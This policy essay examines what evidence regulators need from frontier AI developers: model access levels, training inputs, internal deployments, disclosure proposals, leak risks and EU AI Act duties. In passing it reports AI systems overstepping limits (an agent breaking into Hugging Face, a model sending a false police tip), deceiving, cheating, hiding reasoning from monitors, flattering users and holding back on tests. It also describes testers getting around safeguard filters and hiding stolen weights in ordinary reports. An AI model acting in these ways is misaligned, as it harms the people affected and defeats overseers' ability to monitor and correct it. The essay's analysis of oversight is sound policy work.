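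Grey-box access is especially useful for measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a test question has a one-token answer, and the model gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but a grey-box tester can read the probability from a single query. For longer answers, the tester multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, but this gives only the chance of that exact wording. The method is also harder to use if the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning.

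White-box access helps testers find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Black-box methods are unreliable for this, even if testers have all the training data.

Deeper access also increases the risk of theft. An outsider can use token probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and gradients and activations might reveal some of its weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the model.

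Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to define three levels:

- **Level 1** gives black-box access and basic information, and might suit a minor update.
- **Level 2** gives grey-box access and more detail, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **Level 3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the test result.

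Testers would get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. According to the taxonomy, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model, but companies could already offer Level 2.

### What went into the model

Computing power is the easiest input to check. A regulator can estimate the computation used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, would do about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in President Biden's order. If the company reported a much smaller figure, officials could ask what else the chips were doing. The training run report that Mulani and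 Whittlestone proposed would make this check possible because it would include training time in chip-hours.

By seeing a company's plans for computing power, officials can learn of a larger model before anyone can test it. But the computing power used in training is only a rough guide to a model's ability, partly because a company can get more from an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Plans are more sensitive than past figures because competitors could learn from them that a new model is coming. A company could reveal less by reporting only how much larger the new training run will be than the last one.

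Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn. At a minimum, a company could tell testers which topics and sources it excluded and which potentially dangerous topics it kept. For a fuller account, it could estimate how much dangerous material got past the filters. The fullest disclosure would let testers search the data under controlled conditions. They could then check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training set, but a search would not show what the model learned from the data. A model might also work out a dangerous method from harmless facts.

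A company can list the topics it excluded from its training data without revealing much, but competitors could copy its methods for selecting and generating data. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the minimum information about training data.

Algorithms and code show how the developer turned data into a model. An official could learn from them what behaviour the training rewarded and whether the model reasons in readable text. They reveal more about the developer's intentions and mistakes than about the model's behaviour, which nobody can reliably predict by reading training code. They are also very sensitive, because an inspector who understands a good idea can remember it and use it elsewhere.

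### Other versions and records of use

Officials could test several intermediate versions of a model to see when a dangerous ability appeared and whether later training removed it or only taught the model to refuse. These versions also show what staff were using before release, but they are weaker evidence about the model that customers will get. Letting testers question an intermediate version on the company's own computers exposes fairly little confidential information, but a stolen copy could be almost as valuable as the final model. Officials can test these versions only if the company saves them, so a regulator that wants them should say so before training starts.

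A version of the model without safeguards helps testers tell whether the model can't answer a dangerous question or is refusing to. Testers can also switch off the separate filters to find out which layer of protection was blocking the answer. These tests are a poor guide to what ordinary customers could do with the safeguards on. The version without safeguards is also among the riskiest things to share, because a malicious tester could use it to help with a real cyberattack.

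A model's written reasoning can show whether the model failed at a task or deliberately held back. Michael Bennett, in an essay on how officials might supervise AI companies, calls this reasoning an obvious starting point because companies have already shown it to outside evaluators. But the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the model's answer.

Usage logs record what the model does on real tasks, but not what it would do in situations that have not come up yet. They also contain the private work of customers and employees, so Bennett would keep customer data anonymous.

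### What the company already knows

A regulator would need to see a company's internal test results to understand how it reached its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A regulator that saw only the conclusion would not know how much it depended on that survey.

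Companies can share test results in more or less detail. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. If a company shared its sample sizes and methods, a regulator could judge how much a result means, and with full transcripts it could also check the grading. Transcripts can contain dangerous details, such as information about specific pathogens, so a company may need to make some redactions. Even complete results cannot reveal a danger that the company never tested for.

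Companies can disclose a list of their safety measures with little risk, but a regulator learns little from it without figures for how often the measures fail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe safely, from filters and monitors, whose details could help attackers.

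Sharing those details can also improve the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their filters, and the testers found ways around them, including prompts that worked against a wide range of protections. The companies then strengthened their safeguards. But tests against known attacks can't guarantee how a filter will handle a new one.

A regulator would need to see the company's security arrangements, because testing the model cannot show who can reach its weights or how quickly the company would notice a theft. A written policy describes only what should happen, so the regulator would also want access records and the results of practice break-ins, though even these cannot prove that nobody has already broken in. These documents would be very useful to a thief, so officials might do better to read them at the company's offices than to keep copies.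 Other industries already use on-site reading rooms for sensitive material.

### How much access does an audit need?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how far into a model the probe could see, how much data it had and how large it was. "Data" here means queries to the model and its responses, not the material that developers used to train it. "Compute" means the size of the probe. The researchers ran each combination 64 times on three tasks:

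1. **Fairness:** estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose.
2. **Manipulation:** detect when a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another, using 1,500 small models.
3. **Lies:** detect when a language model is lying, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

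For fairness, they measured the average error. For the other two tasks, they measured the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Cuts error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts error by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is fairly large | Cuts error by 0.02–0.10 |
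| Manipulation | Raises score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the probe can see inside | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | First visible layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

An auditor can measure the fairness gap from the model's answers alone because the gap is a difference between averages of those answers. For manipulation, a probe given only the answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many it was given.

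In the lie test, auditors could partly make up for shallow access with more data. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of the layer nearest the output. With both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

The lie detector's probes were trained on models that researchers had told to deceive. Their average score fell from 0.99 on that type of lie to 0.67 on other types. More data or deeper access sometimes made this drop worse, perhaps because the probes learned peculiarities of their training examples. A regulator should therefore be cautious about using such probes to certify a new model.

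Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so the figures are not a guide to how much access a real audit needs. They do show that the access needed depends on what the auditor is checking. An auditor checking for bias might reasonably accept more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but one checking whether a company is faking its answers should not.

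Real investigations can be much more limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### What staff do with internal models

A regulator can't use any of this access on a model it doesn't know exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement.

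In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose four categories of information:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, and what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to them.
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, and whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
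- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors them, and whether it has tested if a model can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access and what happens after worrying behaviour.

The first two categories could reveal a company's research strategy and working methods. Details of safety measures could help attackers. The main risk of disclosing governance processes is embarrassment if they are poor.

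The paper highlights four questions that would give regulators a lot of information with little burden on companies. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models? What safety measures apply to the internal models? What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how? The company would update its answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

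The proposal defines an internal model by what it is used for, such as AI research or producing training data, so a model already on sale can count. This is sensible because a rule limited to unreleased models would have excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to Philadelphia's police. But the definition might miss a model still in testing, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. The researchers also considered asking companies how many internal deployments they had, but gave this a lower priority. Given the break-in, a simple list of models, including those in testing, seems to deserve higher priority.

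They acknowledge that officials would struggle to verify the reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a false report against the company that filed it. This offers some protection, but only if the falsehood is eventually discovered.

### Matching evidence to questions

A regulator can keep its requests manageable by starting from what it wants to know.

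| Regulatory question | Evidence needed | What could still mislead the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is a more capable model already in use inside the company? | List of internal models, their test scores and their share of computing power | The company leaves a model off the list |
| Is a much larger model coming? | Planned training runs and chip capacity | A better method achieves the same jump with less computing power |
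| Could someone recover a dangerous ability by further training? | Version without safeguards, permission to train it further, account of data filtering | An attacker has better training material than the testers |
| Was the test data in the training set? | Controlled search of the training data | The data contains reworded or translated questions |
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training goals, relevant code, intermediate versions | The behaviour has another cause |
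| Would the safeguards stop a determined attacker? | Filter error rates, past successful attacks, direct access to filters | Someone invents a new kind of attack |
| Could a thief or employee copy the model? | Access records, security tests | An intruder has left no trace |

Suppose a developer has removed material on dangerous viruses from its training data, and its finished model fails a virology test. A regulator would want to know whether someone could train the ability back in.

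1. Officials ask how much of the material got past the filters. If the answer is "a lot", the model may know more than the test suggests.
2. Testers give the same test to a version without safeguards. If it passes, the model had the ability all along and was refusing to show it.
3. If it fails, testers use grey-box access to train copies on increasing amounts of virology material, and they test each copy. If a few hundred examples produce a large improvement, the model probably already had much of the underlying knowledge. If it needs a vast amount, an attacker would be teaching it almost from scratch.
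4. Testers repeat the training on an open model that anyone can download. If it reaches the same score for the same effort, the new model adds little danger.
5. Officials ask who could do this training. If the company lets customers train the model further, a customer might. Otherwise, an attacker would probably have to steal the weights first.

As with any test, if the testers fail to bring out the ability in step 3, they will have shown only that their material and methods were not enough. The exercise also creates dangerous copies, which the testers must guard and then delete.

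If the regulator had tested only the finished model, it would have stopped at the first failed score. But the regulator could answer the question without seeing the developer's algorithms, so it is unclear whether it needs them at all.

### The dispute over algorithms

Bennett supports giving officials extensive powers to demand information but thinks training algorithms are unlikely to interest them. He would let them see any evidence the company's safety team relies on or should rely on, in proportion to its importance. This could include full white-box access to a model and sometimes the training data, for example to check whether someone had tampered with it. He leaves out algorithms partly because they are so commercially sensitive.

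The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by contrast, includes algorithms in the research it would publish. The AI Futures Project wants governments to be able to decide whether particular algorithms are too dangerous to allow, and they need to see the algorithms to do that. It also wants a training record that would expose a developer who had secretly made a model loyal to the company or a government.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee supports this view from experience. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show in advance how each question to the companies related to that risk. It could ask whether their models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all said they did not. But it could not ask the companies to describe their training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding a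 problem it had not already thought of. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints.

The risk of leaks is the main argument for Bennett's position. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under its preferred plan. It puts the figure at 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could come and go, and 14% if they could not leave or send information out. It calls these estimates very rough and says it has no security expertise. It also assumes that American and Chinese auditors would both have access, so its figures are a poor guide to what would leak if a few officials from one country read selected files.

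Bennett's own rule seems to require some disclosure of algorithms. Safety teams read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and this works less well if training has taught a model to hide things there. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, many companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on this reasoning, but several have reported training on it by accident. Before they noticed, those companies could have honestly told a regulator that they weren't training on it. An inspector who checked the training code might have found the mistake.

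To make that check, a regulator could require answers about the few features of training that safety depends on and inspect the relevant code at the company's offices. It does not need a copy of every algorithm. It should do some inspections even when nothing looks wrong, since a company that has made such a mistake may not know it.

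## How far should disclosure go, and what does it risk?

Proposals for disclosure range from publishing a couple of documents to publishing nearly all AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for laws that would make them reveal more, but neither has offered to give up its trade secrets. The AI Futures Project wants to abolish most of those secrets.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a law that would rely mainly on publication. The largest developers would publish a safety framework, explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a system card for each new model. They could redact sensitive details from both. Each company would also certify that it follows its framework. Lying about this would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed it. Anthropic suggests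 exempting smaller firms, perhaps those with annual revenue below about $100 million.

Anthropic wanted light rules because methods for testing models go out of date within months, so a detailed standard could soon be useless. A legal duty to publish would still stop companies from quietly dropping practices that were voluntary at the time. But each company would write its own framework, so a developer that promised little and kept its promise would comply. The system card would be due at release, so the public would learn nothing from it about models that a company used only internally.

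By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thought this was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He now wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

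The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would also have developers publish what they find. One condition for coverage, according to Quartz (2026), is training with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that developers describe their security defences to the public in general terms and give the details to a designated agency on request.

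Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can afford tests more easily than a small one. Publishing algorithms would instead help competitors catch up. Neither Amodei's list of measures nor OpenAI's proposal includes publishing algorithms.

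OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release, once the centre had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

OpenAI accepts that tests at release may not show governments enough. It proposes that independent assessors, certified by CAISI, periodically examine companies' internal models, security and monitoring. Companies would also give CAISI measurements of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. In return, companies would get a single national law that overrides state laws on the same risks.

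Two details weaken OpenAI's plan. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computing power, the company could release the model without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI would in effect make the test optional. The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so it might not have applied when a research model that OpenAI never intended to release took part in the Hugging Face break-in, about six weeks after the plan came out.

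### Publishing nearly everything

The AI 2040 transparency plan is part of a larger scenario about how the world could avoid a race to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the full version, on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together, so each must be able to see how the other uses its computing power.

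The transparency plan separates data centres that serve customers from those that do research. The customer centres run approved models and release only their verified answers. The research centres hold everything needed to train a new model. Companies still own the research centres, but American and Chinese monitors make sure they log all their work in three databases.

| Database | Contents | Who can see it |
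|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Weights, activations, much of the training data, some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Internal | Code, prompts, models' written reasoning and all other research records | People on the site |
| Public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the research centre | Anyone |

Anyone can request an item from the internal database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report. Outgoing data is limited to about 1 megabyte a second, so people bid for the capacity in a continuous auction. Any item or report released this way becomes public, and everyone can read it for free.

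The main argument for disclosure is that it lets more people advise the government. Suppose officials must decide whether a new training method is too dangerous to allow. If the evidence is confidential, they can discuss it only with people who already have access, most of whom work for the company that wants to use the method. Officials could also show the evidence to rival companies and selected academics. But while rivals would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, they would also dislike rules that bind the whole industry, and officials might choose the wrong academics. If the evidence were public, any specialist could analyse it. Officials would still make the decision, but courts and voters could judge whether they had made it fairly.

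This argument is less convincing where a government employs its own specialists, as Britain does. But even independent specialists work less well in secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, recalls that companies had lawyers and communications staff review their answers for METR's risk report. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the evidence. When more people could finally join the discussion, they raised considerations the group had missed. On another project, a METR employee hid from his own manager how the work was going for three weeks.

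Requiring companies to publish their methods would also change which discoveries are worth their while. A company might develop a model that reasons in a form people cannot read if it expected this to give it an advantage over competitors, even though misbehaviour would be harder to catch. Having to publish the method would remove that advantage almost at once. A confidential audit would preserve the advantage and might give the company a reason to persuade officials that the method was safe.

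Publication does not provide a way to settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising but worrying discovery in 2031, American and Chinese regulators disagree about it, and the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that well-informed bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

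### Would the cap protect the weights?

The cap on outgoing data is there to stop someone from stealing the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1 terabyte:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes the thief has the whole channel. With 1% of it, the theft would take more than three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times but would usually lower the model's quality somewhat. A model ten times larger would take ten times as long to steal.

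The cap alone would only slow a thief down, but the public log would give people a chance to notice the theft. Someone who simply copied the weights would have to outbid everyone else for a week and a half, while anyone in the world could inspect the files. A more careful thief could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking reports, though this would be slower because only part of each file could carry stolen data. The log would then make the pieces easier to collect, because an accomplice could download them from the public database like anyone else, without contacting the research centre.

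The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithms. A hundred megabytes of code would leave in less than two minutes, and a researcher can carry a good idea out of the building in their head. The AI Futures Project's rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak depend on what each scheme lets out of the research site:

| Scheme | What may leave the research site | Share that leaks |
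|---|---|---|
| Publication of nearly all research | Everything except the sealed material | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Nothing learned inside; researchers and auditors must stay | About 14% |

In all three, finished weights also go to the data centres that serve customers. The first figure is below 100% presumably because some progress comes from better training data, much of which stays sealed.

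The AI Futures Project lacks security expertise, so it would like specialists to make their own forecasts, and especially to estimate how long each leak would take. A secret project would gain much less from getting an algorithm two years late than from getting it the next day, but the percentages don't reflect this difference.

If the guesses are about right, filtered transparency already loses nearly half of the secrets, and publication loses only another fifth of the total, which makes publication look less damaging. The AI Futures Project adds that the best protection is to discover fewer dangerous algorithms.

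### Theft and spying

Every person who gets access to a model is another person whom a spy could bribe, threaten or hack. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this risk for RUSI, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated each kind of access by how much it would help an attacker. A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. These are the high ratings for six kinds:

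| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Getting around its safeguards |
| Reading its internal workings | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing its internal workings | Tampering; getting around safeguards; real-world attacks; access that continues after the test |
| Training data | Copying the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
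| Computing equipment | Stolen login details; access that continues after the test |

Google supported the project, which covers independent evaluators rather than regulators. The ratings are experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Still, most of the risks would be the same for a regulator, since an attacker could use an official's stolen password as easily as a contractor's.

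The riskiest kind of access overall is the ability to change a model, and regulators would seldom need it. They might need it to test whether an attacker could train a dangerous ability back in, but not to read training records or check security.

Under the AI 2040 plan, the public's experiments on half-trained models could include changing them. The altered model would stay inside the research centre, but it could still give someone a dangerous recipe, because a few kilobytes of text would fit under the cap on outgoing data. The recipe would also appear in the public log unless someone had sealed it first.

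Outside access has led to a serious leak before. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Keeping regulators out would not have prevented two other cases that Hurel and colleagues describe, because neither involved outside evaluators. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. In the other, OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using large numbers of automated questions to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation.

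Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions that other sensitive industries already use. Evaluators should get only the access that each test requires, and their accounts should expire automatically. Companies should screen evaluators and check their security before giving them access. Evaluators should do the most sensitive work on systems from which nobody can export data.

These precautions make confidential disclosure safer, but a regulator that kept files from several companies would still be a tempting target for theft. That is another reason to read the most sensitive material at the companies' offices. If algorithms were published instead, nobody would need to steal them, but the weights would still need protection.

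### Rival states and lost trade secrets

Publishing American research would help China. The METR employee supports publishing it but admits that doing so would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that China would have to publish its research too, and that both countries could check each other's computing. It worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It also wants companies in other countries to catch up, because it fears that a few people could otherwise control all the most powerful AI.

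This reply depends on China accepting the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China would accept such intrusive monitoring just to avoid falling behind. If China refused, the objection would be very strong, because an American law requiring publication would give away secrets for nothing in return.

Companies have their own reasons to object. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, argues that compulsory publication would weaken property rights and remove the incentive to discover new algorithms. AI 2040's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him at length, agrees that it would remove much of the incentive. It considers this an advantage and favors fewer new algorithms, because an algorithm is hard to keep secret and impossible to un-discover. That argument will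 persuade only people who already want progress in algorithms to slow down.

Krier also points out that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power. This weakens the case for publishing them, but it also makes a leak less harmful, because a rival would still need the chips.

Confidential disclosure avoids most of these losses, though an official could leak a secret or later take it to a competitor. It could also make limited publication more trustworthy. Anthropic's 2025 proposal and OpenAI's blueprint both let companies redact their public reports. A regulator with access to the full versions could check whether a company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem.

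Publication is also permanent. A government can narrow a confidential reporting duty that turns out to be too broad, but it cannot take back what competitors have already read. Officials who are unsure how much to reveal therefore have good reason to start with confidential disclosure and publish more later. One AI 2040 author says that the group's wider plan would also work with filtered transparency instead of full publication.

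### Would companies stop looking for problems?

A company that had to publish every result might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models deceive people. The AI Futures Project lists this as a disadvantage of its own plan and calls the likely result "safety theater". Filtered transparency would reduce the problem by showing such results to fewer people.

Open access would let an outsider buy computing time and run an awkward test that the company had avoided. This works only if someone outside thinks of the test and can pay for it, so open access would not fully replace the curiosity of the company's own researchers.

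Confidential disclosure has a milder version of the same problem. Staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect an inspector, or eventually a court, to read them. A government could make this less likely by punishing concealment rather than bad results. Anthropic's 2025 proposal similarly penalises a company for lying about whether it followed its framework, not for reporting that a model behaved badly.

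### What a government might do with the information

Companies may also fear that the government will use what it learns against them. An order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days in June 2026. It required the company to stop exporting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The government believed someone could get around the models' safeguards, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting down both models, which had launched three days earlier.

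Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) interpreted the order as a sign that the administration was newly willing to control the industry. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic was already in a growing dispute with the administration. That dispute made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the order was about security or politics. Wherever the government got its evidence, a company that expects such an order has less reason to volunteer information about its models' weaknesses.

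Krier thinks AI 2040 gives too much weight to the danger from powerful companies and too little to the danger from powerful states. Its authors reply that the American government can already see into data centres and block a model's release. Outsiders cannot check whether the blocked model was more dangerous than its competitors, but they could if the evidence were public. On this point, public transparency is better than confidential disclosure, which gives officials more information without letting anyone else check how they use it.

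The wider AI 2040 plan has a privacy problem, because it would run nearly all AI on computers that governments can monitor. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's guarantee that customers' conversations are not stored would cover the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion would have no such protection. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. This dispute is about customers' use of AI, and a government could require companies to publish their research without monitoring anyone's conversations.

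A confidential system needs other limits on officials. Amodei would let them block models only for four kinds of danger and would add protections against political favouritism. OpenAI would give CAISI no power to block models, which prevents one kind of abuse but leaves the government unable to stop a dangerous release under that law.

### More information than anyone can use

Even at 1 megabyte a second, a research centre could release about 86 gigabytes a day. If all of it were plain text, that would be roughly 14 billion words, which would take about 120,000 people reading full-time to get through, so most of it would go unread by humans.

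Supporters of publication expect people to search the material for what interests them, often with AI tools, rather than read it all. A company that wanted to cheat could not predict what they would look for. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem, but outside experts might have caught it.

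A regulator has far fewer people to read disclosures than the public does, so volume is a bigger problem when disclosure is confidential. But a regulator can assign someone to read a dull security log that the public may ignore.

Letting more people read the records will not help if the records leave out what those readers need. AI 2040 argues that training code and data are easier to audit than weights, which people still struggle to interpret. A commenter on its authors' reply to Krier would rather have the weights, because more of today's techniques for examining a model work with the weights alone. The commenter also doubts that searching the training data would reliably show whether a model will cheat, since developers already try to remove such behaviour and their models still cheat.

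Nobody has settled which kind of evidence is better. The AI 2040 plan would let the public experiment on the models but would seal the weights and much of the training data. The public could ask an AI to study the sealed material but could not inspect it directly. An inspector with white-box access, bound by confidentiality, could see material that even this plan would keep from the public.

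## What do disclosure laws require, and what have they produced?

The first American rule that made frontier developers report to the government lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

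The order required companies to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded the weights. They also had to give the results of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

A separate duty applied to anyone with a very large computing cluster, meaning one that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Its owner had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The two thresholds fit together:

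10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size would need about 29 days to train a model that crossed the reporting threshold. Officials who knew of such a cluster but had received no report of a model could have asked what it was being used for.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a person who wilfully withholds required information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the act to compel reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when the order ended. The government did not publish the companies' reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful.

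Because the duty began with training, it would have covered a research model that its developer never meant to sell. In later laws, more of the duties begin when a developer releases a model.

| Regime | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | Training plans, security, red-team results, large clusters | Commerce Department | During training or planning | $10,000 or a year in prison |
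| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Technical file, risk reports, serious incidents | AI Office | On request, at release, and within days of an incident | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The public | Framework yearly, model report at release | $1 million per violation |
| | Incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, summaries normally each quarter | |
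| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California, plus registration | The public and a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

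Each developer must keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request, although most open models are exempt. An annex to the Act lists what the file must contain, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is trained to optimise. The file must also state where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and how much computing power, training time and energy were used.

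The file nominally covers most of the inputs that advocates of disclosure want regulators to see. But it is the developer's own description of its data and methods, so an official who reads it does not see the data or the code.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

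The public gets much less. The main document every developer must publish is a summary of its training data, and many developers have provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that turns the Act's general duties into specific ones. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

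Under that chapter, signatories give the AI Office two main documents. One is a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks. The other is a "Model Report", which explains, with evidence, why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the company can deliver the full version up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version on time. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

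The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

- **Two days** for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Each deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the Act.

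### From a letter to a fine

The Commission's powers over these models form a sequence:

1. **Ask for documents (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the technical file and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the connection that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
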